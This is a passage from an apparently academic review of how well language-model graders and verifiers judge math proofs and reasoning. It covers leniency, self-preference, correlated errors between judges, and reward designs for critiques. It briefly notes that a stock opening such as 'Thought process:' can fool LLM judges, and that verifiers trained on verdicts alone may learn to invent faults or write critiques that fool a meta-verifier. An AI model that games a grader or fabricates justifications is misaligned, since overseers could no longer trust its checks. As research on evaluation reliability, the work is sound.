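Llama 4 Maverick behaved like the weak step verifiers that accept nearly everything. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, but only because its errors partly cancelled out. In every 100 proofs, it passed about 13 that the experts had failed and failed about 8 that they had passed.

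The gap also depends on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 higher than the experts' on average, compared with 0.11 across all subjects. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the models deduct points when a proof doesn't spell out routine steps in contour integration, which specialists accept.

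Wrong acceptances also outnumbered wrong rejections in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, which compared gpt-oss-120B's grades with GPT-5.4's on 200 solutions. The two disagreed on 17, and a manual check found that gpt-oss-120B had wrongly accepted ten and wrongly rejected three. Its accuracy was therefore 93.5%, assuming that both models were right whenever they agreed. A small grader trained on the Open Proof Corpus scored 71.5% on the same solutions, down from 83.8% on Dekoninck and colleagues' test set, perhaps because the problems were harder and the solvers stronger.

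### Weak proofs without a marking scheme

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) tested how much graders depend on reference material. Experts scored 435 proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on the 0-to-7 scale used at olympiads. Model graders then scored the same proofs with or without a reference solution and a marking scheme that assigns points to each part. The table shows how far the model graders' average score was above or below the experts'.

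| Grader | Neither | Reference solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Every grader was too generous without help, and the marking scheme corrected this more than the reference solution did. Dekoninck and colleagues also found that adding a reference solution made little difference, changing accuracy by between −2.7 and +4.7 percentage points across eight graders. Graders apparently can't judge from a correct proof how much credit a different, incomplete proof deserves. The marking scheme may help partly because the experts used the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes, its average error rose from 0.96 points to between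 1.16 and 1.20.

Grading without the material raised the scores of weak proofs the most. On proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3 without material over-scored by an average of 1.7 points. On proofs worth 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points less than o3 with material. Uncertainty alone could produce this pattern. A grader that couldn't follow the arguments and gave every proof 3 out of 7 would overrate weak proofs and underrate strong ones, whatever their style. It would also look lenient overall, because the experts' average was about 2.4.

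This could explain much of o3's result, since its average without material was about 3.3. It's a poor explanation for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, which gave the same proofs an average of about 5.

Ma and colleagues also read the 20 proofs on which o3's scores with and without the material differed most, by at least four points. They found that 80% of these proofs had sophisticated presentation but fundamental logical errors. One answer to a 2022 Putnam problem relied on an inequality that fails for some of the numbers it must cover. With the material, o3 flagged this error and gave the proof 1 point, but without it, o3 labeled the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7.

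Ma and colleagues don't compare that 80% with the share among flawed proofs that o3 graded correctly. Strong reasoning models wrote all of these proofs, so most of the flawed proofs that o3 caught may have been just as polished. If so, polish can't explain why o3 misjudged these 20.

A grader's inability to solve the problem may matter more. On problems where o3's own proof earned 2 points or less, o3 over-scored by 1.4 points on average when it graded without material. Graders can also make large errors on proofs by weaker models. Ma and colleagues collected proofs from two small models, and about 70% of these proofs deserved zero. Without material, DeepSeek-R1's scores for them were off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 2.8 for the stronger models' proofs, though a proof that deserves zero leaves more room for overrating.

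### Valid work marked down

Ma and colleagues' best grader took the median of five o3 scores, with both kinds of material. It over-scored 10.8% of proofs by more than a point and under-scored 12.2%. They read 50 of the proofs on which it had gone wrong and found several reasons for the low scores:

- **Abandoned attempts.** DeepSeek-R1 began one olympiad solution with incorrect equations, then started again and found a valid proof. The experts graded the final argument, but the grader also counted the failed start against it. Scores in such cases could be close to zero.
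- **One mistake counted twice.** A single error could cost a solution the points for several parts of the marking scheme and also trigger a general deduction for a major error.
- **Demands for trivial justification.** In a valid coordinate proof, o3 mislabelled a point. The grader then treated all the later claims about angles and lines as unjustified.

Two of the three solutions that gpt-oss-120B wrongly rejected in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* used the same sort of argument several times. The model rejected them for not stating the analogy between these arguments explicitly enough.

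Abandoned attempts could be an even bigger problem for step verifiers. A verifier that looks for the first incorrect step would stop at DeepSeek-R1's faulty equations and never reach the valid proof.

The over-scored proofs had quite different faults. One had sections and lemmas that closely matched the marking scheme, but its central claim was false. Another built an elaborate argument about paths without checking that the paths didn't cross. In a third, DeepSeek-R1 claimed that a function was never negative, although it sometimes is, and the grader treated the false claim as a missing justification. A grader has to check the mathematics to find a false claim in a tidy proof, but can see a restart or a wrong label just by reading. This difference fits the idea that graders react to how a proof looks, but Ma and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate types of failure, not to test that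 idea.

### Proofs of false statements

A few of the statements in Gonzalez and colleagues' benchmark turned out to be false. For one of these, an algebra problem, the experts gave the solvers' purported proofs 0 or 0.25, while nearly every model judge gave such proofs 0.9. One of these proofs contained the false claim that K[x, y], the ring of polynomials in two variables, is a principal ideal domain, meaning that every ideal has a single generator. The ideal generated by x and y is a counterexample, since no single polynomial generates it.

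Judges also deducted points from solvers that noticed the statement they were asked to prove was false. One problem asked for a proof that a graph has a unique minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all its points, exactly when two conditions hold. One direction of this equivalence is false. DeepSeek-V3 gave 0.75 to a solver that offered a counterexample, because the solver hadn't proved the statement as asked. Gemini 3.0 Pro deducted 0.1 for a similar reason, while calling the solver's insight "superior to the flawed problem statement".

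The experts' comments make this case less clear. They gave GPT-5 Pro only 0.25 on the same problem. Its answer correctly identified the statement as false but then incorrectly claimed that the second condition alone was equivalent to having a unique tree. DeepSeek-V3's explanation praises that claim as correct. If DeepSeek-V3 was grading the same answer, it deducted points for the correct observation and missed the mistake.

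Another problem asked for a symmetric Venn diagram made of identical convex polygons, which is impossible when there are many sets. Llama 4 Maverick graded a supposed construction and gave it 0.9. The human scores were generous too. One expert called Claude Sonnet 4.5's solution wrong but still gave it 0.75.

The third wrong rejection in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* also involved a faulty problem. The solver correctly spotted that someone had garbled a point in a geometry question when rewording it, but gpt-oss-120B rejected the solution because recovering the intended question required an extra assumption. These are single cases, so they don't show how often graders penalise a solver for being right about a faulty question.

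The judges' explanations also don't show why they gave these scores, because Gonzalez and colleagues asked each judge for a score alone, then showed it the score and asked for a justification. GPT-5.2 Pro called one proof of the false algebra statement "mathematically sound and well-structured" only after giving it the 0.9. The instructions also told judges to grade only by the rubric, which may have made them less likely to question the problem.

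### Knowing the answer doesn't help find hidden errors

Many problems have a final answer, so a checker can look for a wrong answer without following the reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using 237 step-by-step solutions to difficult physics questions written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists and language models helped label the first false step in each solution. Eight models then checked the solutions, with or without being given the correct answer.

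The researchers also ran a controlled test with seven of the checkers. They left each solution unchanged and gave the checker a false answer that they described as known to be correct. The table shows how each change affected the share of solutions in which checkers reported an error.

| Solutions | Answer given to the checker | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The correct answer instead of none | +30 |
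| Correct answer, but a false step | The correct answer instead of none | −8 |
| Wrong answer | The solution's own wrong answer instead of the correct one | −66 |
| No errors | Another solution's wrong answer instead of the correct one | +58 |

Supplying the correct answer helped checkers flag solutions with wrong answers, but there was no sign that it helped them flag solutions with a correct answer and a false step. The flagging rate for these solutions fell by 8 points, though the drop may be due to chance (95% interval −20 to +3). There were only 24 such solutions, and the false step undermined the argument for the answer in only two of them. In eight, the error was in an exploratory passage or the solver later repaired it.

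Overall, giving the checkers the correct answer raised their balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR) from 64% to 80%. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 89%.

The false answers strongly affected how the checkers judged the steps. In 177 cases, a checker had found the exact first error without being given an answer. When Yeadon and colleagues told it that the solution's wrong answer was correct, it passed the solution in 98 of those cases. When they gave it the true answer, it passed the solution in only two.

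False answers also led checkers to invent errors. They newly rejected error-free solutions in 199 cases, and in 165 of those they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. The text of each solution stayed the same, so fluency can't explain any of these changes.

Something similar may happen with proofs of false statements. The wording "Prove that…" implies that the statement is true, and a faulty proof concludes the same. Yeadon and colleagues tested physics solutions, so this is only a possible explanation for the high scores in the algebra example.

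### Is fluency the cause?

The proof-grading studies show that graders are often lenient toward fluent proofs, but they don't show that fluency causes the leniency. In naturally occurring proofs, fluency tends to vary with the strength of the solver and the subtlety of its errors. A stronger model may write a tidier proof and also make a mistake that is harder to find, and either difference could explain why a grader accepts the proof.

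Gonzalez and colleagues looked for a link between scores and the density of LaTeX, the code used to typeset mathematics. Proofs with denser LaTeX got somewhat higher scores from Qwen 2.5 Max (a correlation of 0.17) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.16), but not from GPT-5.2 Pro (−0.04). The two positive correlations each account for about 3% of the variation in scores. The published comparison doesn't adjust for the experts' scores, so some of the proofs with denser LaTeX may have been better.

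Some leniency is unrelated to fluent arguments. Several of the solvers' outputs contained only the problem statement and an error message. The experts gave these 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5. It also gave 0.25 to a proof about a different problem. This looks more like a bias against giving zeros than a response to good writing. Gonzalez and colleagues also report inconsistency in judges allowed to write a critique, which often identified serious flaws and still gave a passing or overly generous score.

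*C2-Faith* (2026) deletes or replaces steps in sound reasoning, then asks model judges to assess the result. The original and altered versions have the same author and subject and nearly the same style, so a fair judge should score the altered version lower because of the missing or faulty step. The judges overrated reasoning with missing steps. This is better evidence that judges overlook gaps than results from natural proofs, where a stronger solver or a more polished style could also explain high scores. However, some deleted steps may be easy for a reader to fill in, and the replacements may not resemble the errors that models naturally make.

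Measuring the effect of style requires grading plain and polished versions of the same flawed proof, with the logic unchanged. Deleting steps while keeping the style the same doesn't measure this effect, and none of the proof-grading studies compared plain and polished versions.

The closest evidence comes from judging tasks other than proof grading. Gonzalez and colleagues cite *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), in which adding an opening such as "Thought process:" to a bad response could get it approved. In Tapwal and colleagues' tests on summaries, padding and a confident tone also shifted some verdicts, though the effect was modest. Superficial features can therefore make some judges more lenient, but how much they affect the grading of mathematical proofs is unknown.

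A test on proofs would also need plain and polished versions of correct proofs. Suppose polishing raises acceptance of flawed proofs from 40% to 55%. If acceptance of correct proofs also rises, from 70% to 85%, polish has made the grader more lenient overall. If acceptance of correct proofs stays at 70%, polish is specifically making the grader miss errors. A stricter threshold might correct general leniency, but to catch the missed errors the grader would have to check the mathematics more carefully.

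## What pairing solvers with verifiers shows about bias toward the critic's own model family

A verifier may also accept a flawed solution because it would have made the same mistake. If so, it should accept flawed solutions most often when it wrote them, less often when a related model did, and least often when an unrelated model did. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this by having 37 open language models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, check each other's solutions to nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge.

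The verifiers wrote out their reasoning and then judged the whole solution, not each step. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right, even if its reasoning was bad.

### Verifier gain

Suppose software keeps sampling solutions from a solver until the verifier accepts one. Verifier gain estimates how much more often the accepted solution will be right than an unchecked one:

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - a, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{a \cdot \text{TPR}}{a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - a)(1 - \text{TNR})}$$

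Here a is the solver's accuracy, and precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The table gives made-up examples for a solver that is right 60% of the time.

| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Verdicts that are right | Precision | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Lenient | 98% | 80% | 67% | 65% | 5 |
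| Balanced | 90% | 30% | 82% | 82% | 22 |
| Strict | 50% | 5% | 68% | 94% | 34 |

The lenient and strict verifiers are about equally accurate, but the strict one improves the results far more. It also takes more compute, because it accepts only 32% of solutions, so the solver needs about three attempts per problem.

The formula pools all problems, so it can greatly overestimate the gain. Suppose a solver is always right on half the problems and right 1% of the time on the other half, and the verifier accepts every correct solution and 20% of wrong ones. The formula predicts that accuracy will rise by 33 points. But on the hard problems nearly every accepted solution is wrong, so even unlimited attempts would raise accuracy by only about 2 points.

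Lu and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the results of real resampling for 144 solver–verifier pairs, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs with a higher predicted gain improved more. The measure seems reliable for ranking pairs, though a correlation doesn't show that it predicts the size of the improvement accurately.

### Checking oneself, relatives and strangers

The main comparison used 21 post-trained models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. Gains from verification were smallest when a model checked its own solutions and largest when it checked those of other families. Models that were better at solving problems tended to accept more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

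The further training seems to contribute to this pattern. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after it and found that the models later accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking their own work, but became better at checking answers from other model families.

One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A solver that checks as it goes has already removed many of the errors it can detect, so when the same model then acts as verifier, most of the remaining errors are ones it has already missed.

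Two other things could produce the same pattern without any bias. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from verification, so a strong model can't gain much from checking itself. Stronger solvers also make errors that are harder to find. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, cites a study in which a verifier's true negative rate fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the solvers got stronger.

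Lu and colleagues averaged each verifier's results over all the solvers in a category, which can make an unbiased verifier look biased toward its own family. When a strong model checks other families, many of the solutions come from weaker models. Suppose an unbiased verifier accepts 70% of wrong answers from strong solvers and 30% from weak ones. If the verifier is itself a strong solver, it will accept 70% of its own wrong answers but only 50% of those from an even mix of strong and weak solvers in other families. A fairer test would keep the solver fixed and compare equally capable verifiers from inside and outside the solver's family.

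The family labels are also rough. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 count as separate families although Alibaba made both, and DeepSeek built its R1 models in this size range on Qwen and Llama models. Some "cross-family" pairs are therefore closely related, so the comparison may understate the difference between related and unrelated models.

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were, rather than relying only on family labels. They converted each solution by 12 of the models into a vector and, for each pair of models, averaged the similarity between their vectors over all problems. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, both within families (24 pairs) and across them (108 pairs). Across families, gains also fell significantly as similarity rose.

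Similarity partly reflects skill, though. Two strong models will often write similar solutions because both are correct, and strong solvers' errors are harder to catch regardless of similarity. The published analysis doesn't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of skill.

### Who accepts whose steps?

Pandit and colleagues make a smaller comparison that does assess individual steps. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions in Hard2Verify, and each model checked all three sets. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's. It was also worst at finding errors in its own solutions, so it was more inclined to approve its own steps whether they were right or wrong.

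GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions, not in its own. Gemini's errors were apparently hard for both verifiers to find, which explains at least part of why Gemini did poorly at checking its own work.

Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the results on correct steps. GPT-5 also accepted its own correct steps more often than other models', although its rates varied less than Gemini's. If GPT-5's correct steps were simply harder to follow, GPT-5 should have rejected more of them too. Each model may find its own notation and shortcuts easier to follow. If so, the preference prevents some false alarms.

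Comparing the two verifiers' catch rates would help to separate leniency from difficulty. Suppose GPT-5 catches 82% of the errors in its own solutions and 73% of Gemini's, a drop of 9 points, while Gemini catches 80% of GPT-5's errors and 66% of its own, a drop of 14. Harder errors should lower both rates by about the same amount. The extra 5 points would then be the two models' leniency toward themselves added together. (These numbers are made up.)

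Claude's errors were the easiest for all three models to catch. As a verifier, Claude approved most steps regardless of which model wrote them, so it could approve its own at only a slightly higher rate.

Pandit and colleagues also found that, for most problems, a model's accuracy in verifying the steps of its own solution was higher than the share of those steps that were correct. They take this as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a verifier that approved every step would have an accuracy equal to that share, so the result shows only that the models did better than they would have by approving everything.

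### Justified and harmful self-preference

A model may prefer its own answers because they are more often correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tasks with known answers. Eleven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models judged their own answers against those of seven other models on mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could call a tie.

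Chen and colleagues used two measures for pairs in which exactly one answer was correct:

- **Legitimate self-preference** is the share of a judge's choices of its own answer that were right. For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 it was about 97%.
- **Harmful self-preference** is how often the judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the other was right. For the same model and problems it was 86%.

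Both figures can be high because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 960 of 1,000 such pairs and wrong in 40. If the judge picks its own answer in 930 of the 960 and 34 of the 40, it is right in 96% of the 964 pairs where it picks its own answer, but it also picks its own answer in 85% of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

The better solvers were generally better judges, but they also tended to be the most likely to accept their own errors. This does little harm on average, because strong models make fewer errors, but it does more harm when software relies on a model to find errors in its own work.

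### What remains after a control

The 86% doesn't show that Qwen2.5-72B favours itself. It may be unable to solve those problems, in which case it might also prefer a wrong answer from another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. For each question the judge had got wrong, they found other models that had got it wrong too, and had the judge compare those answers with the same better answer. The excess self-preference is

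$$\Delta = P(\text{judge picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{judge picks another model's wrong answer})$$

They applied it to reproductions of four earlier experiments, covering 16 models and nine datasets. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The figures for other models' answers are the first column minus the excess.

| Judge and task | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Excess (points) | Wrong answers tested |
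|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 | 58 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH500 | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-27B, MATH500 | 42.7 | 41.3 | +1.4 | 99 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 | 104 |

Over all 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

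The average combines very different cases. On MATH500, seven of the eleven judges were no more likely to pick their own wrong answers than other models'. But on MMLU, Qwen2.5's excess rose with model size, from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for the largest. The strongest judges also made the fewest mistakes, so their results come from small samples, with only 20 questions in the first row.

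That row also starts from 54%, while Chen and colleagues reported 86% for the same model and problem set. The figures aren't directly comparable because Chen and colleagues counted final verdicts after combining the two orders, whereas Roytburg and colleagues averaged the probability of a vote for each answer.

Some of the dispute is about what to measure. The excess shows whether a judge treats its own mistakes differently from other models' mistakes. A developer choosing a verifier may care more about the uncontrolled rate, because accepting a wrong answer is a missed error even if the verifier would have accepted it from any model. Switching to a verifier from another family helps only if the new verifier can detect the error.

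The two groups also report different effects of reasoning before the verdict. Chen and colleagues found that long written reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, including higher self-preference for some Qwen judges. Both results could hold, because Roytburg and colleagues prompted ordinary models to reason step by step, whereas Chen and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length.

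Most of these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may behave differently.

### Recognition, shared mistakes or familiar style

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why a verifier might be lenient with its own solutions. It might recognise its own text and favour it, it might share the blind spot that produced the error, or it might trust writing in a familiar style. The explanations make different predictions about flawed solutions that differ in only one respect:

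| Flawed solution | Recognition | Shared mistakes | Familiar style |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier's own | Lenient | Lenient | Lenient |
| The verifier's own mistake, reworded by an unrelated model | Strict | Lenient | Strict |
| A mistake the verifier wouldn't make, written in its style | Strict, unless it takes the text for its own | Strict | Lenient |

No one seems to have run this comparison on step verifiers, but the existing results bear on each explanation.

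Self-recognition can't explain why similarity between models predicted wrong acceptances in Lu and colleagues' tests, because none of the solutions in that analysis was the verifier's own. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier linked self-preference to self-recognition in judges of news summaries. In Roytburg and colleagues' reproduction, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own weaker summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' weaker summaries, the reverse of what self-recognition predicts. But the control matched which summary lost, not by how much, so the other models' summaries may have been only slightly worse than the winning ones.

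Shared mistakes explain the results best, though not completely. They explain why most self-preference disappears once the control uses questions that both models got wrong, and why a second check by the same model adds so little. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's, they reported results consistent with their main ones, though less precise. If a judge still prefers its own version of the same wrong answer, the wording or reasoning must matter too.

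Familiar style could account for that remainder. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's excess on MMLU may come from a preference, acquired in training, for certain ways of arguing, but they didn't test this. The similarity scores can't show whether style is responsible, because the vectors capture both a solution's style and its argument.

### Nine judges, two votes

If unrelated models also share mistakes, a verifier from another family gives less protection than it seems to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often nine frontier models from seven families were wrong on the same questions, and found that as judges they carry about two effective votes, a finding Gupta and Joshi also mention.

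The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and a judge was wrong if it disagreed with the most common label. Kohli calculated the correlation between every two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide, and used the average φ in a formula from survey statistics:

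$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

Here k is the number of judges, and n_eff is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable. With φ fixed at 0.391, n_eff could not exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, no matter how many judges were added.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges gave the same label, that label was wrong 9% of the time.

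Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but that can't explain the whole result, because the figure rose only to 2.67 on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed. The figure was 1.99 on a set of paired answers with definite labels. Asking the judges to reason in writing first increased the correlation and lowered the figure for the main dataset to 1.94.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) found somewhat more independence. Ten open models counted as about 3.5 independent votes when choosing between answers, and as 2.9 to 3.4 on two further datasets. None of these panels checked mathematical steps, so the number of effective votes among step verifiers is unknown.

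Family made little difference in Kohli's main test. The two same-family pairs had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. The published error rates imply that when Claude was wrong, Gemini was also wrong about 74% of the time. The corresponding figure for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are from the same family, was 64%. On the paired answers, the gap between same-family and other pairs was larger, at 0.11.

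This doesn't contradict the larger gains that Lu and colleagues found across families. Their models were smaller and varied more in ability, and they also found that similarity mattered even between families. That a verifier comes from a different company is weak evidence that it is independent of the solver. A developer could learn more by running both models on solutions with human step labels and counting the errors that both miss.

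## Training experiments that supervise the critique as well as the verdict

When a solution is wrong, a verdict-only reward gives an invented fault the same credit as a real one. To test whether this makes critiques worse, researchers can train two copies of a model on the same examples, rewarding one for its verdicts alone and the other for its critiques too. If the second copy writes better critiques and its verdicts are no less accurate, the verdict-only reward was probably part of the problem. But the second copy might also write better critiques because its reward gives it more information about what is wrong with each solution. A decline in a model's critiques during verdict-only training would be stronger evidence, since extra information can't explain it.

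### Meta-verification in DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao and colleagues added a check on the critique in four steps:

1. They trained a first verifier with a verdict-only reward.
2. Mathematical experts read its critiques and scored each one 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the faults it listed existed and justified its score for the proof.
3. They trained a meta-verifier on the experts' scores. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, lists what is wrong with the critique, and scores it.
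4. They trained the verifier with the meta-verifier's score as an extra factor in its reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Of the four earlier critiques of a fatally flawed proof, the one with the invented fatal flaw now gets a reward of 0 if the meta-verifier scores it 0. The one that calls the real flaw minor gets 0.25 if its meta-score is 0.5, and the one that reports no flaws still gets 0. The sound critique is the only one with a reward above the average of about 0.31, so it is the only one that training now reinforces.

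The meta-verifier doesn't have to be very accurate to change which strategy scores higher. In the earlier example, a verifier that judged proofs by length and tone and invented faults scored 0.80 on average, against 0.75 for one that looked for real faults. Suppose the first verifier is right about 80% of flawed proofs and 80% of correct ones, and the meta-verifier accepts all real faults and a share q of invented ones. The first verifier then scores 0.4 + 0.4q, which is less than 0.75 when q is below 0.875, so the meta-verifier only needs to catch just over one invented fault in eight.

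On held-out proofs, the critiques' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier predicted the experts' proof scores as accurately as before. This result would be expected if verdict-only training had not penalized invented faults. But the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, whose scores were also the training reward, so they could have risen because the critiques became more accurate or because the verifier learned to write false critiques that the meta-verifier accepts.

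The published outside checks don't settle this. Experts graded the finished proofs, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but that tested the proofs, not the critiques. Shao and colleagues also say that labels produced with the meta-verifier's help agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figure. Experts could test the critiques directly by scoring ones from before and after the change without knowing which were which.

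### Comparing critiques with expert analyses

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared verifiers' critiques with analyses written by experts. The experts, who had doctoral-level training, read 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would repair. A language model, gpt-oss-120B, then scored each verifier's critique against the experts' analysis. Its scores agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

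The table shows how often four verifiers rejected flawed proofs, and how often they did so with an acceptable critique. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Verifier (2026) | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected with an acceptable critique | Correct rejections with a poor critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 55.1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21% |
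| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 8% |

A "poor" critique may be incomplete rather than false, so these rates don't measure how often models invent errors. They are still direct evidence from mathematics that strong models often reject a proof without explaining well what is wrong with it. Claude rejected about half as many flawed proofs as GPT-5.5, but when it did reject one, its reasons were usually acceptable. Across the eleven models tested, requiring an acceptable critique lowered balanced F1 by 9 points on average.

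Kong and colleagues used the same comparison as a reward to train a verifier with 35 billion parameters. They had about 2,000 expert annotations, mostly of flawed proofs, and worried that training on these alone would teach the verifier to reject too often. They had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that passed a further check. The finished system runs the verifier eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it.

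The trained verifier reached an F1 of 82.1 on held-out proofs, well above GPT-5.5. That score measures only verdicts, so it doesn't show that the critiques improved. It also reflects the combined effect of the new reward, the repaired proofs and the eight runs.

### Controlled comparisons with judges

The cleanest comparisons come from judges that choose the better of two answers. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues trained judges with either a verdict-only reward or the product of a verdict reward and a rationale reward. The rationale reward depends on which of the judge's reasons match points made by human annotators, and on where they come in its list:

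$$R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{matches}} \frac{\text{matches among the first } k \text{ reasons}}{k}$$

Here |H| is the number of human points. Suppose there are four, and the judge lists five reasons. If its first and third reasons match, the reward is (1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. If the matches come fourth and fifth, it is only 0.16. False reasons therefore lower the reward only when they are listed ahead of real ones.

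In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter reward. Their judge earned 1 if it chose the right answer and a second model found that its critique captured the main reasons in a reference critique, and 0 otherwise. They measured how often a right choice came with a critique that failed this test.

| Measure | Before training | Verdict-only reward | Critique rewarded too |
|---|---|---|---|
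| Human points recovered, general requests (Wang and colleagues) | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Human points recovered, creative writing (Wang and colleagues) | 23.9% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| Right choices with poor reasons, HelpSteer3 (Lai and colleagues, 14B model) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Right choices with poor reasons, PPE (Lai and colleagues, 14B model) | 36.9% | 45.7% | 26.9% |
| Right choices with poor reasons, PPE (Lai and colleagues, 8B model) | 45.2% | 47.4% | 34.9% |

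HelpSteer3 and PPE are datasets of human preferences between answers. On PPE, both trained versions of the 14-billion-parameter model chose the right answer 65.7% of the time, but the version rewarded only for verdicts gave poor reasons far more often. In both experiments, verdict-only training also made critiques worse than they were before training, which is stronger evidence that the reward does harm than the gap between the two versions. The decline was small for the 8-billion-parameter model on PPE, and that model's reasons improved slightly on HelpSteer3, so verdict-only training doesn't always make critiques worse.

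Wang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the reasons. Before training, 18% of them praised one answer without comparing it with the other. Verdict-only training raised this to 62%, and the combined reward cut it to almost zero. The combined reward also raised the average score on two other benchmarks, from 76.8 to 82.9 for one model and from 80.3 to 84.6 for another. The improvement in reasons carried over less well, and the final score on creative writing was only 1.4 points above the untrained model's.

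Wang and colleagues found that rewarding the reasons alone didn't work, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. A reward for good reasons needs to be tied to the verdict, or it can replace bad reasoning with this inconsistency.

The measurements in *R-Align* are less independent. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference critiques and judged whether other models' critiques matched them. When Lai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, it had the lowest rate of poor reasons of any model. For PPE, Gemini was told which answer had won before it wrote the reference, so the reference could be a rationalization. The HelpSteer3 references are more reliable because Gemini compiled them from human judgments, and the improvement on HelpSteer3 was about as large.

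### Learning from a limited number of human critiques

Human critiques are expensive, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained a separate model to predict what a good critique should mention. It learned from 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, then wrote lists of key points for another 48,000 that had only a verdict. A checker marked each point as matched, missing or misstated in the judge's critique. With m matched, u missing and e misstated points, the critique's score is

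$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

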